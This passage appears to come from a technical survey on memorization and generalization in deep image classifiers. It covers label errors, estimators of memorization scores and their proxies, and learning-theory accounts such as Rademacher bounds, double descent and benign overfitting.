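Correcting the labels changes accuracy far less than these rates suggest. Networks trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points when scored on the new ones, even though Volkov and colleagues accepted any valid label for an image with several. This is probably because many of the mistakes are systematic and also occur in the training set. For example, both sets contain many tigers labelled "tiger cat", which is a striped domestic cat. A network that learns this mistake is marked correct for repeating it, so the mistake adds little to the gap. Northcutt and colleagues saw the same effect when they scored 34 networks only on mislabelled images. The network that agreed most with the wrong labels ranked 29th on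 the corrected ones.

Wrong labels are more of a problem in test sets of difficult images, because a mislabelled image seems difficult when good networks' answers don't match its label. Half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of those on which Volkov and colleagues reached a decision have no correct label. Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in the rebuilt ImageNet test set are wrong. These errors may explain part of networks' lower accuracy on that set, though perhaps the same part that Engstrom's correction explains, since workers are less likely to select a mislabelled image.

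### How large a gap do random label errors cause?

Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random in both the training set and the test set. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training accuracy of 100%. If it also predicts the true class of every test example, its measured test accuracy is 95%, because 5% of the test labels are wrong. Its gap is therefore 5 points.

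That gap is real memorization. Without a mislabelled image in its training set, the network would have given the true class, so each wrong label has a memorization score of 1 and every other label scores 0. The match breaks down if only one of the two sets has wrong labels:

| Where 5% of labels are wrong | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Labels memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
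| Both sets | 100% | 95% | 5 | 5% |
| Training set only | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Test set only | 100% | 95% | 5 | none |

Cleaning only the test set, as several of the projects above did, can therefore hide memorized label errors.

The example also assumes that wrong training labels don't worsen predictions on other images. They would with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Even if that image always belonged to the same class as the test image, the copied label would match the test label only when both were right or both were wrong in the same way. With ten classes that happens 90.3% of the time, so the same 5% of errors causes a gap of 9.7 points.

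### A worked audit of a 24-point gap

In a hypothetical example, a network has 100% training accuracy and 76% accuracy on an official test set of 10,000 images, collected a few years after the training data. An auditor wants to know how much of the 24-point gap is due to memorization.

The auditor removes near-duplicates, sets aside 10,000 randomly chosen training images, and trains the network from scratch on the rest. The network again fits all its training labels, and it gets 7,600 of the official test images and 7,900 of the set-aside images right. The set-aside images come from the same distribution as the training set, so the 3-point difference is an estimate of the shift. Both accuracies have sampling error, which gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If earlier tuning had inflated the official score, the true shift would be larger.

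Experts then check the labels of the set-aside images and find 500 that are wrong, with no pattern to the mistakes. The network's predictions differ from all 500 of these labels, so they count as errors. Its other 1,600 errors are on correctly labelled images.

| Part of the gap | How the auditor estimates it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 79% on set-aside images − 76% on official test images | 3 |
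| Label noise | 500 of 10,000 set-aside images | 5 |
| Remainder | 1,600 of 10,000 set-aside images | 16 |
| Total | 100% − 76% | 24 ± 0.8 |

Sampling error is shown as a margin because it could have raised or lowered the total. Memorization accounts for the 21 points that are not due to the shift. These points correspond to an average memorization score of about 0.21. About 5 of them come from wrong training labels and the other 16 from correct ones.

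## How can one tell which labels a network memorized?

The memorization score compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. Computing it separately for each example in a dataset of 50,000 would take more than a million training runs. Feldman and Zhang found a way to score all 50,000 with a few thousand runs, and other researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one run.

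### Why leaving out one example at a time costs too much

Suppose a network trained without a certain photograph has a 50% chance of labeling it correctly. If we train k such networks, the share that labels it correctly has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / k), which is 0.1 for k = 25. We need another 25 networks for the next photograph, because the first 25 all trained on it. For 50,000 photographs, this takes 1.25 million training runs, and cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 5 million. The method also needs some networks trained on the full dataset, but these can be reused for every photograph.

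One run of Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 took about four hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 1.25 million runs would take one processor about 570 years.

### The subsampled estimator

Feldman and Zhang leave out many examples at once:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each with m of its n examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. Run every network on all n training examples, including those outside its subset, and record which ones it labels correctly.
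4. For each example, split the networks into those that trained with it and those that trained without it. The estimated score is the share of the first group that labels it correctly, minus the share of the second.

The saving comes from reusing each network for every image. If each subset holds 70% of the CIFAR-100 training images, each network contributes to the in-sample accuracy of the 35,000 images it was trained on and to the out-of-sample accuracy of the other 15,000.

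This procedure estimates a slightly different quantity from the original score, namely the example's average memorization score over random training sets of size m that contain it. For that average, Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the expected squared error:

E[(estimate − average score)²] ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2,

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The first two terms come from chance variation within the two groups of networks, and the third allows for the possibility that one group ends up with too few. The size of the dataset enters only through the ratio m/n, so a million examples need no more runs than 50,000 do.

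A larger m brings the estimate closer to the original score but leaves fewer networks that trained without any given example. Feldman and Zhang used m = 0.7n, with t = 4,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and t = 2,000 for ImageNet, where each run takes much more compute. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train with a given image and 1,200 without it. The bound on the squared error is then 1/1,200 + 1/2,800 ≈ 0.0012, so the typical error in the score is at most 0.035. With 2,000 networks, it is at most 0.049. The real errors are smaller because the proof uses each network for only one of the two groups. The ordinary standard error for the difference between shares of 2,800 and 1,200 networks is at most 0.017.

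Training fewer networks makes the scores less precise. Kozal and colleagues trained 250 networks on random halves of the data, and for that number the same bound on the error is about 0.13. An error of that size is small enough for comparing the histograms of whole datasets, but it can easily move a single image across a threshold of 0.25.

### An example with eight networks

Suppose eight networks each train on a random half of a set of bird and aeroplane photographs. The table covers two training photographs (the ordinary sparrow and the heron seen from below) and one test photograph of another heron seen from below.

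| Network | Sparrow in subset? | Answer on sparrow | Heron in subset? | Answer on heron | Answer on test heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | right | yes | right | right |
| 2 | yes | right | no | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | no | right | yes | right | right |
| 4 | no | right | no | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | yes | right | yes | right | wrong |
| 6 | no | right | no | right | right |
| 7 | yes | right | yes | right | right |
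| 8 | no | right | no | wrong | wrong |

Networks 1, 3, 5 and 7 were trained on the heron, and all four label it correctly. Of the other four, only network 6 does, so the heron's estimated score is 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75. All eight networks get the sparrow right, so its score is 4/4 − 4/4 = 0.

With only four networks in each group, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.35. Another eight networks could easily give the heron a score of 0.25 or 1.

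### Influence from the same runs

In the last column of the table, three of the four networks that trained with the heron correctly label the test heron, compared with one of the four that trained without it. The influence of the training heron on the test heron is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Grouping the networks by whether they trained with the sparrow instead gives 2/4 − 2/4 = 0, so the sparrow has no measured influence on the test heron.

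A training example's influence on another example has the same formula as its memorization score, except that accuracy is measured on the other example. The memorization score is thus an example's influence on itself. Once the networks are trained, one can compute every influence just by running each network on the test set and regrouping the answers. For CIFAR-100, this gives an influence for each of 500 million pairs of a training image and a test image.

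With so many pairs, some will show a sizeable influence by chance. Feldman and Zhang therefore keep a pair only if the two images have the same class, the training image's memorization score is at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image is at least 0.15. Requiring the same class leaves 5 million candidate pairs on CIFAR-100. To check the thresholds, they ran the selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other. With a threshold near 0.1, the runs agreed much less.

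The images in most of the selected pairs look alike to a person. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which result from how the dataset was collected. More than 80% of the selected pairs have an influence below 0.4, and these usually show similar objects in unrelated photographs. Earlier researchers found no such pairs in MNIST when they left out single examples, while the subsampled runs yielded 35.

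### How stable are the scores?

Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores from two independent sets of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the scores hardly differed. They repeated the estimate with ResNet-18, Inception and a 100-layer DenseNet, which are convolutional networks of quite different designs, and the sets of memorized images overlapped heavily. Where the scores differed, the differences followed the networks' accuracy, as expected, because the scores are calculated from accuracies.

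Memorization scores still depend somewhat on network size. When Kozal and colleagues widened a ResNet-18, the average score soon stopped rising, but the number of images with the highest scores kept growing. The deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 gave clearly lower scores than ResNet-18, although Kozal and colleagues caution that both overfit in their experiments. A score therefore depends on the dataset and training recipe as well as the image, so published scores are only approximately right for a new network.

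Kozal and colleagues also tested the subsampled estimates against direct leave-one-out training, which they had enough compute to do for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. The correlation was 0.76. For each image, they trained only one network without it and compared that network with the same single network trained on the full dataset. Random differences between individual networks lower the correlation, so the true agreement is probably better than 0.76.

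### What the smaller training sets change

The error bound covers only the average score on training sets of size m. That average tends to be higher than the score on the full dataset, because networks that train on fewer images predict left-out images less well.

The average memorization score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so comparing gaps shows roughly how much too high the subset scores are. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, ResNet-50 networks reached 72.3% test accuracy when trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 and about 76% when trained on all of it. If both groups fit all their training labels, the average score is about 0.28 on the subsets and 0.24 on the full dataset. Some of the 18,099 images that scored above 0.25 would therefore score below it on the full dataset, but finding out how many would require far more training.

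Using a much smaller training set distorts the scores. When Kozal and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to a tenth of its size, the most common score rose from around 0 to around 0.1, which means that even typical images had become a little hard to predict.

The average over subsets is better for some purposes, because the original score can depend heavily on whether one particular similar image is in the dataset. Averaging over random subsets reduces this dependence. When m = n/2, the average influence is also close to the Shapley value, a standard game-theory measure of how much each member of a group contributes to a joint result.

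### What do high, middle and low scorers look like?

Feldman and Zhang showed images with scores near 0, 0.5 and 1 from the ImageNet class "bobsled" and the CIFAR-100 class "bee". Many of the images scoring near 0 are typical views of the object. Those scoring near 1 are unusual, very ambiguous or mislabeled.

In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sorted images by the consistency score, which is closely related to the memorization score. The consistency score is the chance that a network trained without an example labels it correctly, averaged over training sets of different sizes. For training sets of a single size, this chance is the out-of-sample accuracy used in the memorization score.

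To estimate the consistency score, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of each size from 10% to 90% of the data. Networks classify typical images accurately even when trained on the smallest subsets, but most images lie on a continuum and need more data. One example from the middle is a photograph of a rocking chair, which has a few similar neighbours but differs from ordinary chairs. A network trained without this photograph may classify it correctly or incorrectly, probably depending in part on which of the similar photographs are in its subset.

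For the lowest-ranked images, accuracy stays low even when networks train on 90% of the data, and is sometimes below chance. Jiang and colleagues marked some of these CIFAR images as probably mislabelled, some as ambiguous, and others as valid but odd, such as a burning "forest" and a fallen "bottle". More data can make predictions on the ambiguous images worse, because it strengthens the general pattern that points to the wrong class. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning the rule for English past tenses.

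Both mislabeled images and correctly labeled rare images can thus get high memorization scores. The score doesn't distinguish them, so someone cleaning a dataset still has to look at the images.

### Why retraining only the last layer fails

Most of the estimator's computation goes into training whole networks. Feldman and Zhang hoped to avoid this with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on each random subset. This cut a training run from four hours to about 20 seconds. It seemed promising because the last layer alone has more than 200,000 parameters for 50,000 images, enough to memorize a lot.

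But the shortcut found only 38 memorized images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It also selected 457 pairs with an influence of at least 0.15, most of which had no visual similarity.

Because the frozen layers had already trained on the left-out images, they give the heron a representation close to those of the other birds. A new last layer can then label it correctly without training on it. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the layers that build this representation.

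The experiment shows that the last layer has little left to memorize once the earlier layers have finished, but not that it is unable to memorize. In an experiment by Kozal and colleagues, new last layers correctly classified a substantial share of images with high memorization scores, using representations that a network had learned from other classes. Those layers had only ten classes to separate, which may have made the images easier to classify. Kozal and colleagues also note that researchers still disagree about where memorization is located, with some evidence for the last layers and some for individual neurons scattered across the network.

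### Influence functions

An influence function is a formula that predicts the effect of an example without any retraining. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, give the version for an example's effect on itself:

I(i) = −gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, which lists how quickly that loss changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The formula predicts how much the loss on example i would change if training gave the example slightly more weight. A large negative value means training on the example greatly improves the network's prediction for it.

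The method works well when the training loss has a single minimum that moves smoothly as the weights of the examples change. But the loss of a deep network has many minima, and retraining without an example may end in a different one. The Hessian is also too large to compute exactly. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, it would have more than 100 trillion entries. Li and colleagues say both problems make the approximation worse in deep networks.

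### Proxies from a single training run

Other proxies use a network's tendency to learn typical examples early and memorized ones late, which can be recorded during a single training run. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up each example's loss over all of training. The total is small for an image the network learns at once and large for one it gets wrong until the final passes.

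Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when an image's pixels change slightly. The idea is that a network fits an odd image by drawing a small special region around it, so the loss bends sharply there. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) estimates curvature from the network's response to random changes of the image, repeats this after every pass through the data (every fourth pass for ImageNet), and averages the results. The images with the highest curvature are rare or mislabelled.

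Ravikumar and colleagues compared five proxies with Feldman and Zhang's published scores, using an Inception network on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the correlations, first over all training images and then over the most memorized ones (5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 50,000 for ImageNet).

| Proxy | What it measures | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, top | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, top |
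|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss curvature | How sharply the loss bends around the image | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Forgetting | How often the answer turns from right to wrong | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Loss sensitivity | How much the loss responds to changes in the image | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative loss | Total loss over all of training | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

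Cumulative loss agrees best in every column. It takes about a ten-thousandth as much compute as the subsampled estimator and a fourteenth as much as curvature. Final loss does poorly on CIFAR-100, probably because a network that eventually fits every image has a tiny loss on both typical and memorized ones. Forgetting is almost useless on ImageNet, possibly because the network never learns some images and so can't forget them.

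Ravikumar and colleagues emphasize another measure of agreement, cosine similarity, which makes the proxies look much better. For the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, loss sensitivity has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the scores but a correlation of only 0.39. Those images all have high scores, so a proxy that gave them all the same value would also have a cosine similarity close to 1. The correlation is more informative, although it somewhat understates how well a proxy does on these images, because their true scores differ so little that noise accounts for much of the ordering.

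How well this works depends heavily on how "learned late" is defined. Kozal and colleagues record the step after which the network's answer stays right until the end of training. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by their subsampled scores. Ravikumar and colleagues instead used the first pass in which the answer is right to look for labels they had changed at random, and it did barely better than chance. A network often predicts an image's wrong label once by luck and then stops predicting it.

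On that same task, with 1% of CIFAR-100's labels randomly changed, a mislabelled image had a higher cumulative loss than a correctly labelled one 98.9% of the time. Curvature did almost as well, at 98.6%. However, random changes are the easiest label errors to find. A tiger labelled "tiger cat" is much harder to spot when hundreds of other tigers have the same label.

Some proxies need only the finished network:

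- Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, measure how well an image's own class surrounds it in the network's output space, compared with how well all the classes together do.
- Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise inside the network and record how much it takes to dislodge the prediction. Images with high memorization scores give way under less noise, and the correlation is strong on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

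Torkamani and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 most memorized CIFAR-100 images appear in each proxy's top 500. Chance would give five. The top 500 by the network's loss include 19, even though the loss's ranking of the whole dataset has a correlation of 0.51 with the memorization scores. The top 500 by their own measure include 88, and its correlation is 0.76 in absolute value. That is the best of five settings, which they compared on the same scores. 88 is still few, although even an excellent proxy would fall well short of 500 because many of the highest scores are nearly tied.

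The single-run proxies are therefore useful for roughly sorting a dataset and finding labels to recheck, but they are poor evidence that a network memorized a particular label. To get better evidence, an engineer could retrain the network without the images that a proxy ranks highest, removing a few hundred at a time.

### Near-identical examples shield each other

Suppose the training set has two almost identical photographs of the heron from below and nothing else like them. A network trained without the first still trains on the second, so it labels the first correctly, and vice versa. Both photographs therefore score close to 0, although a network trained without either would probably label them "aeroplane". Becker and colleagues raise this case as an objection to the score.

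The score is arguably right by its own definition, since each photograph's label can be predicted from the rest of the data, which includes its twin. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network learned a general rule about herons. The duplication also hides how useful the pair is. Removing one photograph hardly changes accuracy on a third heron because its twin remains, so neither seems to have much influence.

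The subsampled estimator can still partly detect memorization when a photograph has a near-duplicate, because it often leaves out both. With m = 0.7n, a network trained without the first photograph has a 30% chance of having trained without the second as well. If networks trained on at least one of the two always classify the first correctly, and those trained on neither do so 10% of the time, accuracy without the first is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Its estimated score is then 0.27, just above the threshold of 0.25, while a heron photograph with no near-duplicate would score 0.9. With three near-identical photographs, the score drops to 0.08. Training on half the data instead would give each photograph in a pair a score of 0.45, so the choice of m matters a lot for such images.

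Near-identical images with different labels have the opposite effect. If one is labelled "crab" and the other "spider", a network trained without the first will probably label it "spider". Both images score near 1 if the network fits both. Ravikumar and colleagues found such conflicts among the 32 CIFAR-100 images with the highest cumulative loss.

A direct remedy is to search for near-duplicates first and leave out each group as a whole. Each group then gets one score, so a pair of herons would get the 0.9 that either would have had without the other in the training set.

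### Does the score measure difficulty or storage?

Becker and colleagues also argue that the score measures generalization. For networks that fit every training label, it ranks images only by how hard they are to predict from the other images. To measure storage separately, they tested how well an extra output layer could learn a random label for each image. On CIFAR-100, the results had a correlation of only 0.08 with the memorization scores, although repeated measurements agreed closely with each other.

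The objection is correct about what varies between images, but a hard image gets a high score only if the network also fits its label. If nothing else in the data helps predict that label, the network can only have learned it from the example itself, so for a fitted label, being hard to predict is the same as being memorized. The two differ only when the network doesn't fit a hard example, which then gets a score near 0.

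The low correlation shows that the score is a poor guide to how much a network retains about an image. A random label has nothing to do with what the image shows, so to learn it, the network only has to tell that image from the rest. It may be able to do this for a photo of an ordinary sparrow, whose real label it never needed to memorize.

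## Why did memorization puzzle learning theory?

Theorists long had a clear reason to expect little memorization, because learning theory implied that a learner that fits every unusual label should predict badly. Yet deep networks fit nearly all of these labels and often predict well. Theorists have since made more progress explaining how such networks can predict well than why the most accurate ones memorize.

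### The classical account

A learning algorithm picks one classifier from a set called the model class. A neural network's model class contains every classifier that some setting of its parameters produces. The algorithm looks for a classifier that does well on the training set, and a larger class is more likely to contain one that does well there by luck.

Uniform convergence rules out this kind of luck. It means that, with high probability, training error and test error are close for every classifier in the class at once, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. The guarantees that follow have the form

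test error ≤ training error + capacity term,

where capacity is the ability of the class to fit arbitrary labels. The term grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples.

Rademacher complexity measures capacity with coin flips. Give each of the n training inputs a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the classifier in the class H that agrees with these labels best:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n ],

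where h also answers +1 or −1 and E averages over the flips. A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, because that classifier agrees with half the flips on average. A class that can fit every pattern of flips has complexity 1. For two-class problems, the capacity term is essentially R(H) plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample, so a complexity of 0.05 limits the gap to little more than 5 points.

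As Feldman describes the standard view, a model needs extra complexity to fit each mislabelled example or outlier. Regularization penalizes complexity during training, so a well-tuned learner leaves such labels unfitted. On this view, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as capacity grows, because a model class that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits chance details.

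### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether limited capacity could explain the success of deep networks. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks with the usual settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network restricted to simple classifiers should have failed to fit them.

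The three networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly when trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). With the true labels, all three reached 100% training accuracy under the same conditions.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
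| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorized the examples that didn't fit it.

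Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image differently or replaced them with random noise. The networks fitted these images too, and began fitting them sooner than real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same class.

On ImageNet, an Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes. With weight decay and dropout, it still fitted 91.2%, leaving the training error of about 9% that Feldman cites. This regularized network had a test accuracy of 0.09%, so its average memorization score was about 0.91, and it had memorized more than a million labels without fitting the whole training set.

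When a network was trained on ImageNet's true labels, turning off explicit regularization (data augmentation, dropout and weight decay) lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8% and widened the generalization gap from 14 to 40 percentage points. But 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so these techniques can't be the main reason that the network generalizes.

### Why the classical bounds became vacuous

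The random-label experiment comes close to directly measuring the Rademacher complexity R(H) of a model class H. If the class can fit almost any labels on the training images, R(H) is about 1, and the guarantee becomes "test error ≤ training error + 1", which is useless because it holds for every classifier. A bound that depends only on the class also gives the same limit on the generalization gap for the Inception network with 14% test error as for the same architecture with 90%.

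Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. In their construction, the first layer maps each image to a different number, which orders the images along a line. Each hidden unit switches on just before one image, so setting the units' weights from left to right can correct the output for each image without changing the outputs for earlier ones.

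Counting only the networks that training actually reaches doesn't always solve the problem. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which the classifiers have a test error of at most some small ε, but the tightest two-sided uniform convergence bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε, even if it covers only classifiers that gradient descent picks. The boundaries between classes are simple overall but have tiny irregularities, which make the bound large.

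They also checked published bounds based on the size of a network's weights. On MNIST, their results imply that ten times as much data cut test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds almost five times larger. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches. However, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses uniform convergence to explain good predictions in some linear regression problems, by considering only solutions that fit all the data and have weights of limited size.

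Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that when training labels are noisy, no valid bound on an interpolating network's generalization gap can be lower than the noise rate, however much data there is.

### Implicit regularization and margins

When many parameter settings fit every training label, the training algorithm determines which one the network ends up with. The algorithm's tendency to favour some settings over others is called implicit regularization. It is clearest in linear models, where gradient descent that starts from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm exact fit for a kernel method on MNIST. Its test error was only 1.2%, and adding explicit regularization did not improve it.

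Another approach bounds the generalization gap using the classifier's margins. The margin on an example is the classifier's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. A large model can therefore have a small bound if its margins are wide.

Neither quantity has settled the matter. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images with a wavelet filter, test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls finding the right measure of complexity for different settings "a challenging puzzle".

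Feldman's more basic objection is that implicit regularization doesn't explain why training error is near zero when the generalization gap is large, since a strong enough preference for simple models would have left the odd labels unfitted. Implicit regularization may still explain why training selects a good model among those that fit the data.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve to much larger models. They trained models on 10,000 MNIST digits using N random features (fixed random functions of the image), adjusting only the weight of each feature. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every training label but could not predict new digits. With still more features, the error fell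 again, to below the lowest error of the smaller models. This pattern is called double descent.

Belkin and colleagues explain the peak in test error by the norm of the model's weights. At the peak, very few settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, so the model may need huge weights that make its predictions swing wildly between examples. With extra features, many settings fit exactly, and the one with the smallest norm gives smoother predictions. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the scaled norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

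They expected ImageNet networks to remain on the classical side of the peak, because fitting a million examples in a thousand classes might take about a billion parameters. That estimate looks much too high, since an Inception V3 with fewer than 30 million parameters fitted 95.2% of the labels when ImageNet was randomly relabeled.

Double descent explains why a larger interpolating model can beat a smaller one, but it doesn't compare a large model that fits the odd labels with an equally large one that doesn't. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) similarly argues that theorists understand about 95% of double descent, but that the part they understand has little to do with why fitting noise does so little harm.

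### Is simplicity an explanation?

Belkin and colleagues call the choice of the smoothest exact fit a form of Occam's razor. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this kind of preference explains most of the puzzle and is not special to neural networks. Wilson gives the example of a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It follows a simple curve when the data do, but can also fit pure noise.

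Wilson also points to an older kind of bound. Before seeing the data, assign every classifier h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

A classifier that compresses to a small file can have a large weight, so this bound depends on the network that training found and not just on its class. It can therefore differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. Storing 50,000 random ten-class labels takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the second term greater than 1, while a network trained on true labels may compress much further. But the network would have to compress to about 700 bytes for the bound to guarantee a gap below 20 points on 50,000 examples with 99% confidence.

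In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that explanations of this kind lack a theorem like the one behind the classical account. That theorem links generalization to the capacity of a class of classifiers, and it gives a small class of very complicated classifiers the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The researchers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which also depends on the language used to describe the model. A class can also have few parameters and still have unlimited capacity, as the one-parameter curves sin(αx) do.

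Wilson's bound applies to individual classifiers, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is not the missing theorem. It is tight only when the weights assigned to classifiers in advance happen to favour those that fit the data, which is an assumption about the data. Their argument seems right, although the bound is still useful for checking a particular network. The bound also does not explain why networks trained on natural images should be compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, such as regularities in the world or in the way people build datasets, but endorse none.

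Wilson's method for reproducing benign overfitting also includes a loss function that requires a fit to the data. The method can show that this requirement need not ruin predictions, but it assumes the requirement from the start.

### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Suppose each of 100 training examples has a feature x, which is +1 or −1, and a target y. The true rule is y = x, but random noise shifts each target up or down by 0.5. Each example also has a random ID tag from a very large set, and no two training examples share one. A linear model predicts ax plus a correction specific to the example's tag.

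The exact fit with the smallest norm sets each correction to the difference between y and ax. Minimizing a² plus the sum of the squared corrections gives a = (x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀₀y₁₀₀) / 101, or about 0.99. The training error is zero because the corrections contain all the noise. A new example almost certainly has a new tag, whose correction is zero, so the memorized noise doesn't affect it. The average squared error on new examples is about 0.2526, compared with 0.25 for the true rule.

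This works only if there are enough tags and their effect is small:

- If only 200 tags existed and the training examples used 100 of them, half of all new examples would pick up another example's noise. The error would rise to about 0.38.
- If each tag entered the model as a feature of size 10 instead of 1, the corrections would need much smaller weights and would absorb half of the real pattern. The slope a would drop to about 0.5, and the error would double to about 0.5.

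Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version for the exact linear fit with the smallest norm. Noise does little harm if the data vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others, where the fit can hide it. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the expected error, where σ² is the noise variance, k the number of strong directions, and R the effective number of weak ones. So k must be much smaller than the number of examples n, and R much larger. The total variance must also be small relative to n, or the fit distorts the real pattern, as the oversized tags did.

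These conditions are easy to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, they hold only if the variances shrink at almost exactly the right rate.

Overfitting that does almost no harm to predictions in this way is called benign. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with tempered overfitting, which makes predictions clearly worse but still roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, as at the peak of double descent. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a standard example of tempered overfitting. With noisy labels and plenty of data, its error approaches about twice the minimum possible error.

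### Harmless interpolation and useful interpolation

Feldman accepts that interpolation can be harmless but objects that this doesn't explain why the best classifiers on many datasets interpolate. In the problems these theorems cover, some method that doesn't interpolate does as well or better. In the tag example, for instance, a model without tags fits none of the noise and has an error of 0.2525, slightly lower than the 0.2526 of the model that memorized the noise.

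Interpolation may be a side effect of efficient training, since gradient descent converges faster on some problems when a single solution fits every example. Feldman finds little evidence for this in neural networks, where interpolation doesn't seem to affect training speed much. Nearest-neighbour methods and boosting also tend to interpolate, though they don't use this kind of gradient descent.

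Bartlett and colleagues asked only when a perfect fit is compatible with accurate prediction, and it is fair to defend their benign-overfitting theorems on that basis. If fitting the noise doesn't reduce accuracy, engineers have no reason to prevent it. But this doesn't explain why preventing it would lower accuracy.

*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) gives a stronger reply by describing a setting in which good prediction requires nearly interpolating the training data. The setting is linear regression with more input variables than training examples. With twice as many variables as examples, a signal variance of 1 in each target and a noise variance of 0.01, the best predictor has a training error of only about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. A learner that stopped at a training error of 0.01, to avoid fitting the noise, would predict worse. Once training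 error is well above the best predictor's, the loss in accuracy grows at least in proportion to the training error.

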